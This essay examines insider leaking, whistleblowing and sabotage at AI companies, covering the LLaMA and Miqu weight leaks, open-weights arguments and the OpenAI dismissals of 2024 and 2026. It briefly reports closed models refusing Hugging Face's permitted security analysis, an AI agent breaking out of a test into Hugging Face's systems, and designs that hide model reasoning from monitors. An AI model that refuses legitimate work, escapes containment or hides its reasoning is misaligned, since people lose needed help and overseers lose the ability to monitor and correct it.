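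Sabotage is the clearest case of blocking by an insider. An engineer who corrupts a training run because she thinks the model is dangerous overrules every colleague who thought it safe enough to train. Someone who leaks a document to stop a release also overrules her colleagues, although she may see herself as the cautious one. A company that lets any one reviewer stop a publication has the same problem, and could reduce it by letting the reviewers vote.

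Publishing is harder to reverse than blocking, because a group that holds back a document today can release it next month but can't take back a release. This gives people a reason to wait when they are unsure, but a weaker one if the danger they want to expose is a few days away.

### The record of people who refused to conform

The main objection to the principle of conformity comes from historical cases. Daniel Ellsberg, the analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the hopelessness of the US military position in Vietnam, would almost certainly have lost a vote on the leak among everyone cleared to read them. The 2013 version of the paper also raises the case of Galileo, and admits that it is embarrassing for the argument to imply that he should have obeyed the Church. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession, adding cases such as Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet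 Tubman. It argues that punishment, tribal loyalty and conformity already hold people back so strongly that another reason to defer would mostly slow progress.

Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that counting more people in the imagined vote might justify Ellsberg's leak, since many outsiders would have voted to see the documents. They also say the curse may have done some good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority, but that would not make it useful where people no longer defer so much. They suggest this may now be true of science, because it awards its prizes for originality.

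I find the last reply the most important, because it turns the matter into a factual question about each workplace.

Researchers at a young company full of confident people may be too ready to act alone, while staff in a secretive organisation may be far too reluctant. Cato Unbound's *The Role of Whistleblowers and the Importance of “Going Public”* (2019) quotes Ellsberg as writing that the mystique of secrecy in national security is "a compelling deterrent to whistleblowing", because telling secrets there looks like treason. The 2013 paper accepts that where such pressure to stay silent persists, removing only the curse could make things worse.

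That version also warns that conformity helps powerful groups hold together. In its example, any member of a cartel of mafia bosses could destroy the cartel by withdrawing, so society is better off if each boss follows his own judgement. Likewise, a company that conceals a serious danger would benefit from employees who defer to one another, and an internal vote among people who took part in the concealment would be worth little.

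Existing institutions may also fail because they are slow, or be wrong for a long time without anyone inside noticing. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *What We Owe Whistleblowers* argues that national security policies made behind closed doors have repeatedly proved deeply flawed, and would have done more harm if insiders had not disclosed them. *The Unilateralist's Curse* allows for such failures by recommending deference to an institution only if universal deference would lift the curse, though it concedes that this rule may sometimes favour a biased institution.

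### When the company is the one acting alone

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks society often contains the damage. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because many later stages exist to catch the dangers. He thinks the curse matters most in areas without such stages, namely small chances of extreme harm, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. He thought future AI would belong to all three, though the AI of 2016 did not.

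Armstrong applies this to companies as well as individuals. A large technology company can release a product to so many people at once that regulators may be unable to undo the harm, so it shouldn't rely on its own first estimate of the benefits. Ten years later, AI companies still make that estimate largely for themselves. Government institutes and other outside evaluators test some models before release, but the companies don't have to listen to them, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). If five companies could each release a system worth −1, and each judged independently, the chance that at least one would release it is again 58%.

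This limits how far deference to an employer can go. If every employee defers to her own company, the curse moves from individuals to companies, and the most optimistic company decides. The 2016 paper makes the same point about national laws and geoengineering. An insider may therefore be right that her company is acting on an outlier's judgement, but her own leak is still one person's decision, and thousands of people across the industry could make a similar one. If she leaks the model itself, she also increases the number of people who can misuse it or release it further, which raises N.

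Having more people judge the case before the decision avoids that problem. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) proposes a board that could review the risks of a particular model or publication, check the company's existing reviews or commission an outside one. Such a board would help against the curse only if its members had sources of information other than the company's management and could delay a release.

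## Belief that models should be open

Some people who work on AI think that anyone should be able to download a model's weights, run the model on their own machines and change it freely. An employee who believes this may see a review board that can delay publication as another barrier to openness. Many people who share the belief work for companies whose policy is to publish weights. Leaking goes further than wanting models to be open, because the leaker publishes a model that belongs to someone else.

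### Where the belief comes from

The oldest source of this belief is the culture of the programmers who used the early computers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the late 1950s and 1960s. In his book *Hackers* (1984), the journalist Steven Levy called their unwritten rules the "hacker ethic". It included the rules that all information should be free and that access to computers should be unlimited. The MIT hackers even applied these rules to physical tools, picking the locks on rooms where colleagues kept ones they wanted. The ethic suited a small laboratory, where sharing a program helped everyone with little risk of harming anyone.

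Richard Stallman, a programmer from MIT's AI laboratory, gave the ethic a legal form. In 1983 he announced a free replacement for Unix, a commercial operating system. Free software gives its users the right to run, study, change and share a program, and Stallman's licence uses copyright law to keep those rights in later versions. Only the copyright holder can grant such a licence, so Stallman and his volunteers wrote new code instead of publishing Unix's. An insider who copies her company's model can't make it free in this sense, because she doesn't own the rights to it.

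The activist Swartz (2008) went further in the *Guerilla Open Access Manifesto*, which was about scientific papers that publishers kept behind expensive subscriptions. Vice's *Aaron Swartz’s ‘Guerilla Open Access Manifesto’ Is More Important Than Ever* describes the text as joint work with other activists. The manifesto addresses insiders, the students, librarians and scientists who already have access, and says they have "a duty to share it with the world". It argues that copying a paper takes nothing from its owner, so it isn't theft in the ordinary sense, and that the laws against copying are unjust because corporations bought the politicians who passed them. It concludes that nobody owes obedience to such laws, so people with access should copy what they can and put it online. Swartz later downloaded a large number of papers from JSTOR, a journal archive, on the MIT campus. Federal prosecutors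 charged him, and he took his own life in January 2013, before the case went to trial.

The argument applies only partly to model weights. Copying them leaves the original in place, but a copied model can do work for whoever holds it, including work its developer trained it to refuse. The papers were already in print for anyone who could pay, so free copies mostly cost the publisher fees. Swartz also called on people to "come into the light" and break the law openly, in the tradition of civil disobedience, but the people who posted the two best-known leaked models stayed anonymous.

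### The present case for open weights

An AI employee today is more likely to hear practical arguments. In July 2026 a group of technology companies published a letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", which IT-Online's *Tech leaders clash over open source AI* (2026) prints in full. The signatories argue that outside researchers can examine a published model and find faults that would stay hidden in a closed one. They expect competition to spread the gains more widely, because a start-up or university can build on a model without paying to train it. They also say that customers keep control of their data and don't depend on a single supplier.

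The argument for poorer countries is similar to the last one. The Hindustan Times editorial *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* argues that relying on a single supplier lets one government switch off another country's AI overnight. With open weights, smaller countries can build their own systems without renting from a foreign supplier.

The signatories concede that nobody can control weights after release, and that modified versions are hard to trace. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has called open models ungovernable for that reason, according to LeMagIT's *Défense de l’IA open weight* (2026). OpenAI nevertheless signed the letter, as did Google, though both keep their strongest models closed. The number of signatories grew from 25 to nearly 150. Anthropic was the only large developer of language models that did not sign, but its chief executive also rejects a ban on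 open weights. A belief in open weights therefore does little to identify a likely leaker, since company leaders may share it. The signatories also consider unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models a legitimate concern that targeted laws should address.

The advocates' best recent example comes from Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish open models. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a security test and into the company's systems (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). Hugging Face asked leading closed models to help analyse the attack, but their safety rules blocked the work, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). The company instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. Willison considers this the strongest case yet that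 unequal access to models harms software security. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls that overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

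Even if Delangue is right, his example supports developers publishing their own models. Hugging Face had GLM-5.2 because the company that made it had released it, so nobody had to take it without permission.

### LLaMA, March 2023

Meta announced its LLaMA language models at the end of February 2023. It offered them case by case to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry, under a noncommercial licence, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Approved researchers received the model weights, so each could copy them.

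Within about a week, a user called "llamanon" posted the weights as a torrent on 4chan, an anonymous forum. A torrent lets people download a file from one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Someone then proposed adding the link to Meta's page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, under the title "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently". The proposal placed the torrent next to the link to Meta's application form, and Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* describes it as a dig at the application process.

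That joke is almost the only public clue to llamanon's motive. It is consistent with a belief in openness, mischief or a wish to impress the forum. The torrent first appeared in a thread where people tried out chatbots for role-play, so llamanon may have just wanted a better chatbot. Futurism's *Loose Lips* infers that the leaker was probably someone with early access, but nobody has publicly confirmed who it was. The person who posted the file may not be the person Meta had approved.

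Meta did not deny the leak and would not discuss its origin with The Verge. The researcher Matthew Di Ferrante compared the leaked files with the official ones and found they matched. Meta sent takedown requests and, in one to GitHub, called a posted copy a copyright infringement. It kept sharing LLaMA with approved researchers, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*.

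The leak first benefited people who were willing to ignore the licence. Researchers at Stanford built Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that follows instructions, but held back its weights while they talked to Meta. *Runaway LLaMA*, a newsletter article, notes the irony that bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers obeyed the rules, but still concludes that openness does more good overall. In July 2023 Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download and allowed most commercial uses. Meta had wanted to share its models before the leak, and there is no public evidence that the leak changed its plans, though someone who favours leaks might count the release as a success.

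### Miqu, January 2024

Mistral, a French developer, had built its reputation on open models. At the end of January 2024, an unknown user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, and an anonymous post on 4chan linked to it the same day. According to The Decoder, Miqu did at least as well as Mistral's best open model in most of the first tests that users ran.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then explained on X where the file came from, blaming "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers", according to VentureBeat. The file was an old model that Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2 and shared with a few customers. Their copy was quantised, meaning it stored each number in fewer bits to save space, which somewhat reduced its quality. It also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer trace a copy, but Mensch did not say publicly whether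 the watermark had led Mistral to the customer.

The employee worked for a partner company, and partors' staff are the insiders a developer knows least about. The only public description of the motive is "over-enthusiastic", which comes from an executive who had good reason to play the matter down. Other people gave the leak an ideological meaning afterwards. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *Ethical issue(s)*, one user described it as being about "open access to knowledge, the democratization of ai". The leaker may have thought so too, or may have wanted to show off.

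Mensch responded mildly. He opened a thread on the model's page titled *Might consider attribution*, and the file stayed up. Dozens of users thanked him or joked, and several asked for the full-quality version, since the model had already leaked. One objected angrily that the model was stolen and that Mistral might have had reasons for not releasing it, such as faults it had yet to find. Another user told the objector that his side had lost. The mild response did Mistral little harm, because the model was old and the company could not recall it, and it probably earned some goodwill. Other over-enthusiastic people may also have learned from it that leaking a model wins praise.

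No employee of the developer is known to have been involved in either leak. In both cases, the company had given copies of the weights to people outside it, which OpenAI and Anthropic rarely do with their best models. The leaks are therefore weak evidence about what an engineer inside a closed company would do, but better evidence that a developer loses control of the weights once partners have them.

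### Accidents and break-ins since 2025

There appears to be no public case from 2025 or 2026 of an insider publishing a closed model's weights because they believed the weights should be open. This is only mildly reassuring, since companies may have missed such cases or kept them quiet. Several other incidents look similar in headlines but had different causes.

In March 2026 Anthropic exposed nearly 3,000 internal files, including drafts about its unreleased Mythos model, because its website software made uploads public by default. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) traces this to a misconfiguration, and no insider intended it. In April a few members of a private chat group used Mythos without permission. One of them was a contractor for Anthropic, and his access helped the group guess where the model was, according to Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg.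 Anthropic can cut off this kind of access, and there is no report that the group copied the weights.

In October 2026, hackers twice broke into Fireworks AI, which runs models for other businesses and had signed the open-weights letter. They used its internal credentials the first time and went through a cloud supplier the second. They reached some customers' datasets and incomplete model weights, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026). 林's *警惕AI資安風險* (2026) reports a suspected link to criminals who resell stolen access to language models, so the motive was more likely money than a belief in openness.

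The closest case to a deliberate disclosure involved information rather than model weights. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information* that OpenAI parted with two safety researchers and a programme manager who allegedly shared sensitive details with an outside testing group. The allegation has more to do with safety than with open access.

### What a four-month lag does to the argument

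An insider who wants the public to have a powerful model should consider how soon the public would get one anyway. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Its estimate in October 2025 was three months. In April 2026, for example, the Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi K2.6, which scores about 152 on Epoch's index of general ability. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153, had come out five months earlier.

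So a leak mostly brings the date forward. Let L be the number of months from a closed model's release until someone publishes an equally capable open one, and s the number of months that pass before the leak. If the public gains b a month from having the model and suffers harm h, then

value of the leak = (L − s) × (b − h) − c

where c covers costs that don't depend on the lag, such as lost trust and tighter controls on every colleague. Take made-up values of 3 for b, 1 for h and 5 for c, and suppose that the leak comes after one month. With a lag of two years, the leak is worth 23 × 2 − 5 = 41. With a lag of four months it is worth 3 × 2 − 5 = 1, and if the insider waits one month more, the result is −1.

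A short lag before open models catch up shrinks a leak's benefit and harm in the same proportion. It can make a mildly good leak not worth its drawbacks, but it can't make a harmful one good. If an insider tells herself that a leak is harmless because the lag is short, the same reason implies that it would achieve little. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can already do many of the coding and agent tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue.

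A leak also benefits the wrong people. Nearly everyone named in the case for open weights, from start-ups to universities and public institutions, needs a legal right to use the model, which a leak doesn't give them. They also need the hardware, and just loading a one-terabyte file of weights takes 13 accelerator cards with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A university in a poor country would probably have to rent these from a hosting company, and a reputable company would refuse to run a stolen model. Criminals would use the model anyway, so b falls while h stays the same.

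The formula leaves out any effects, good or bad, that outlast L. Open developers, for example, could train their own models on a leaked model's answers and catch up sooner. The four-month figure is also an average, and it measures how long ago closed models had the same ability, not how far ahead they are now. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) cites GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on another index in June 2026. That matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, but the best closed model already scored 60.

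### Models held back as dangerous

That distance matters most when a developer withholds a model because of what it can do. In leaked drafts, Anthropic called Mythos far ahead of any other model in cyber ability and planned to release it first to a small group of customers, who would test it for security work. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. After jumps that large, the average lag is a poor guide to how long other models will take to catch up.

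The lag in cyber ability is also longer. AISI put it at four to seven months for GLM-5.2, down from six to ten for earlier open models. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cyber than the strongest closed American models.

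A delay of a few months can give defenders the time they need. Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them. Suppose that a withheld model can find a set of serious flaws, that software companies need six months to repair them, and that a comparable open model will appear in the seventh. If everyone waits, attackers get the ability after the repairs. If an insider leaks the model after one month, attackers have five months to exploit the flaws. The simple formula does not apply here because h is no longer constant, and most of the harm falls in the months that the leak adds. If open developers also decide to hold back such a model, L may be very long.

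Believers in openness can fairly reply that secrecy may not keep the model from attackers either. The chat group reportedly gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. But Anthropic could shut the group out, whereas nobody can withdraw a published file. Believers may also suspect that "too dangerous to release" is marketing. They could be right about a particular model, but a leak can happen even if only one person with access comes to that conclusion.

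### Jobs where openness is the policy

An insider who believes models should be open can lawfully act on that belief by building open models, while many insiders with other beliefs have no such alternative. Mistral, Nvidia and several Chinese companies publish weights. A closed company may also offer such work. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, two days before it released GPT-5 only as a service. The open model scores 141 on Epoch's index and the closed one scores 150.

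This probably weakens the motive somewhat. The strongest believers in openness may never join a closed company, or may leave it for one whose policy they like, and an engineer who can publish good work under her own name gives up a lot by stealing. Nobody seems to have measured the effect, and it can't be judged from the two known leaks, because both came from companies that were unusually willing to share but had also handed out more copies.

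Taking a job at an open-model developer doesn't suit everyone. Many of the strongest open models come from Chinese developers, and a researcher in California may not want to move to Beijing or may fear that the move would hurt her career. Changing jobs also doesn't help someone who believes that a particular model at her current employer should be public, and taking its secrets to the new job would be a different breach.

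Policies can also change after people have joined. Meta published its Llama models for years, but in April 2026 it released Muse Spark without the weights. A researcher who joined Meta because it was open may now resent the change and have access to a closed model. A company like this could tell its staff which older models it plans to publish, and when. An employee who knows that a model will be public in six months has less to gain from leaking it, and she can argue for an earlier date without breaking any rule.

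## Belief that a company is reckless

An employee who thinks her company is heading for a disaster usually wants fewer people to have its models. She might want it to delay a release, run a test it skipped or publish its own test results. Many AI researchers have such worries and express them openly. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints two posts by people who were then on OpenAI's safety staff. Mikita Balesni put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%, and Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what the company did but very happy to be free to say so. OpenAI dismissed both of them, and their colleague Jasmine Wang, around 1 October 2026. The company says they mishandled sensitive information, which they deny.

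### How fear can seem to justify a breach

The reasoning from fear to a leak can take the form of a sum. About eight billion people are alive. If leaking a document lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million, it would save, on average,

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 lives

Against 8,000 lives, a confidentiality agreement and a career count for little. Adding future generations makes the number far larger.

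The weak point is the assumption that a leak would lower the risk by one in a million. An employee who believes there is a 10% chance of extinction still doesn't know how much a leak would change that chance, or in which direction. Suppose she thinks a leak is 60% likely to lower the risk by one in a million and 40% likely to raise it by the same amount, perhaps because rivals would rush to copy the leaked method. The average number of lives saved then falls to 1,600. If the leak is actually 45% likely to lower the risk and 55% likely to raise it, it causes 800 deaths on average. High stakes increase the harm of being wrong as much as the benefit of being right, so they can't settle whether she should act.

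The calculation also compares the leak with doing nothing. She should compare it with the best thing she could do without breaking confidence, such as complaining to a regulator, and count only the difference. The same calculation would justify arson at a data centre as easily as leaking a memo, so someone who accepts it for the leak needs a separate reason to reject it for arson.

An employee may also decide to do the same thing without any calculation, simply because she objects to the company exposing people to a danger they never agreed to and hiding it from them. Her case then rests on the concealment, so it justifies disclosing only the facts the public needs to judge the danger.

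### What a worried employee can do

The table ranks the possible acts, starting with the one that does least harm if the employee has misjudged the danger.

| Act | Harm if she is wrong | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dissent inside the company | Lost time and strained relations | Yes |
| Resignation, in silence or with a public warning | The company loses her skills, and she loses her access and income | Mostly |
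| Protected report to an authority | An investigation that finds nothing | Mostly, since officials can close the case and keep the papers private |
| Unauthorised sharing with an outside evaluator | More people know a secret, and companies trust evaluators less | Partly, since an evaluator can delete files but not forget them |
| Leak to the press | Rivals learn the secret, or the public gets a misleading story | Hardly |
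| Theft of evidence in bulk | An unguarded copy of secrets, most of them unrelated to her complaint | Hardly, once someone else has a copy |
| Sabotage of a training run | Wasted computing power, or a hidden fault in a model that people rely on | Yes if colleagues notice early, otherwise perhaps not |
| Leak of the model weights | Anyone can misuse the model | No |

The order is a judgement, and the more harmful act is sometimes easier to reverse. A company can restart a sabotaged run from a saved copy but can't recall a news story. Sabotage still ranks below a press leak because it deceives colleagues who will test and release the model. Theft of evidence could move up the table if the employee copies one document and takes it to a regulator. Keeping thousands of files on a home computer is worse than most press leaks, because a thief or a foreign service could find them.

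Resignation has a longer record in AI than any of the riskier acts, though each resignation leaves fewer people inside the company to object. In 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superhuman AI, left saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, gave up equity so that he could criticise the company. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight departures of safety-minded staff around that time. PC Gamer's *OpenAI hardware leader resigns over concerns about surveillance of Americans* (2026) reports that a hardware leader named Kalinowski resigned in March 2026 over the possible use of OpenAI's technology for surveillance and autonomous weapons.

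Resigning can have a large effect. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a public warning that AI might wipe out humanity. Lawmakers took notice, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI later endorsed slowing the most advanced work, as staff had urged that summer in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal reconstruction of the dispute carried by Hindustan Times, Coxon had reacted to a report on OpenAI's rogue agents that OpenAI had allowed outsiders to write. The authorised report and his resignation together achieved much of what a leaker might hope to achieve.

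The law protects only some reports. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. It protects them when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior with power over the matter, but not when they report to journalists or private evaluators. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it has broken the Act.

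### Why leaking the weights contradicts the fear

Someone who thinks a model is too dangerous for its own developer to handle has strong reason not to leak its weights, because a leak makes the model available to everyone else and nobody can undo it. A leak also helps slower companies catch up, which leaves the leader less time for safety work before a rival overtakes it. The one safety argument for leaking is that outsiders could study the model and show how dangerous it is, but they would confirm any danger only after criminals had the weights too.

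Leaking evidence does not create this conflict. A rival would learn almost nothing about how to build a model from a log showing that a company skipped a promised test. Sabotage, whatever else is wrong with it, is also consistent with the fear, because the saboteur is trying to stop or slow what they fear.

Evidence of recklessness can also reveal trade secrets, however. If a memo warns that a new design hides a model's reasoning, competitors who read it also learn that the design works. This happened with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most advanced released model. On 1 September 2026 the news site The Information reported that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report confused, but worried about an industry race towards models that nobody can monitor. The three dismissed researchers, whom OpenAI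 investigated over the story, say the story damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits to such designs. A leaker who cares about safety would therefore have to remove the technical details first, but a reporter might not believe her without them.

### The dismissals of April 2024

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner worked on the team that Leike co-led, and Izmailov had worked on it before moving to research on reasoning. According to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, OpenAI fired them after an internal investigation, but the first reports did not specify what they had allegedly leaked.

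Aschenbrenner disputes the charge. He says he shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he had removed anything sensitive, that colleagues often sought feedback this way, and that the company objected to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He believes the real reason OpenAI fired him was his security memo, but the company denies this. Izmailov does not appear to have given a public account.

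Both sides agree that Aschenbrenner shared the document outside the company, but they disagree about whether it was confidential and whether sharing it was the real reason he was fired. Both could be partly right, since the company could have found a real breach by someone it already wanted to fire.

### The Right to Warn letter, June 2024

Two months later, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Four of them still worked at OpenAI and signed anonymously, and two came from Google DeepMind, though The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* describes them all as former OpenAI staff. The signers said that ordinary whistleblower laws deal with illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

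They asked companies for four commitments:

1. Companies would not make staff promise to avoid criticism, or take away vested pay as punishment for it.
2. Staff could raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Staff could also criticise the company in public, provided they protected its trade secrets.
4. Companies would not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

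OpenAI replied that it already had ways for staff to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline. The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) sums up the letter as a request for freedom to raise concerns, internally and in public, without fear of retaliation. The letter's fourth commitment went further, because it would excuse some unauthorised disclosures. The signers accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process where one exists, but they did not say who decides whether a process is adequate. If the employee decides, a company that makes the commitment has promised to tolerate any leak by someone who distrusts its hotline.

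The letter's complaint about agreements that silence staff had some basis. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had dropped exit terms under which departing employees could lose vested equity if they criticised the company. In August 2024, a US senator asked OpenAI for records on allegedly illegal agreements that might stop staff from going to regulators, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki.

At least one disclosure from this period corrected the public record. Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India in 2022, as part of its Bing search engine, before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. According to a letter to OpenAI from two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, Microsoft first denied this, then reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee spoke out. The disclosure was about a past event that others could check, and it didn't give anyone a more capable model.

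### The dismissals of October 2026

The 2026 dispute grew out of a change in how AI models reason. Since late 2024, leading models have written out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. People can read these steps and sometimes catch a model misbehaving. Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper arguing that developers should preserve people's ability to monitor this reasoning. In summer 2026, staff at AI companies began discussing designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less.

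Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar one, which Balesni discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he then gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and was investigating July's attack on Hugging Face. METR hired Greenblatt to help. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak argued internally that METR would not get enough access. He says he communicated with Greenblatt over OpenAI's internal Slack and over Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

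After The Information's story about Astra, OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

OpenAI says that the three researchers it fired violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. In its 9 October statement, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes at length, the company says the investigation found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. It also promises to remain "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith.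 OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny that they were The Information's source and say they don't know who was. They also say contact with outside evaluators was part of their work. Korbak tried to follow policies that the company was still writing during the investigation, and Balesni kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Greenblatt also denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

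OpenAI had given Wang access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says that she asked for this access to be removed when she no longer needed it, and that the IT department did not act. She also says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

Parts of the public explanation are hard to reconcile. Korbak says that OpenAI gave his communication with METR as the only reason for his dismissal, but *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to METR. Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed the executive's email, while a spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem. OpenAI said that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the sole reason for the dismissals. Disappearing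 messages are weak evidence of leaking because, as Korbak points out, many careful engineers would use them too.

These gaps do not prove that OpenAI used a pretext. Employers often have legal reasons to keep evidence private, and the company may know of conduct that neither side has described. The public evidence doesn't show whether the three broke a clear rule, an unclear one, or none at all. It also doesn't prove that they leaked information or that OpenAI dismissed them for their views.

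### What has happened since

Twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 29 October. They described the three researchers as apparent whistleblowers, which is not a legal finding, and asked what information the researchers had shared and why that justified dismissal. They also asked him to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. The answers were due on 13 November and do not appear to be public.

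The most serious claim in the lawmakers' letter, which cites The New York Times, is that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that tests had to move fast so that models could ship on time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, adds that OpenAI later replayed the attack with new monitors, which flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. If both accounts are right, the two employees gave a correct warning through a permitted route and changed nothing, which is the experience most likely to make a colleague lose faith in such routes.

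On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other outside evaluators, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In September Altman had promised evaluators access like an employee's, but the agreements offer less. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo's assessors may speak to and can withhold information for security or commercial reasons. Assessors approached by an employee outside that group must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR report. OpenAI says that no standards exist yet for this work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

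Apollo has some protection against pressure. It will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential details but not unfavourable findings. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but notes that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. All three dismissed researchers object that the arrangement makes it easy to hide problems. Wang had earlier said she feared employees would be too afraid to tell auditors the truth, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. An employee with a complaint about her managers would gain little from an assessor who must involve the company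 before hearing her.

On the same day, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports the company's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has found. The allegations are unproven. But the attorney general, one of the officials to whom safety staff may legally report, is now asking a court to change how OpenAI works, so an employee with relevant evidence has less reason to assume that only a newspaper would act on it.

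### Sabotage

The best-known accusation of sabotage against an AI company's own staff comes from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In October 2024 it said it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with a research team's model training. It said online claims that the interference had affected more than 8,000 processors and caused losses above $10 million were seriously exaggerated. ByteDance later said in a notice that he had tampered with code because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources, and it sued him in Beijing for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. He reportedly denied responsibility, and no judgment appears to be public. The motive ByteDance alleged was a workplace grievance unrelated to the dangers of AI.

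There appears to be no public case of an employee sabotaging a model or a training run to make AI safer. Such sabotage could easily go unnoticed, because training runs often fail on their own and a deliberate failure might be mistaken for a faulty chip. Meta's technical report on its Llama 3 models (2024) counts 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training, or nearly eight a day.

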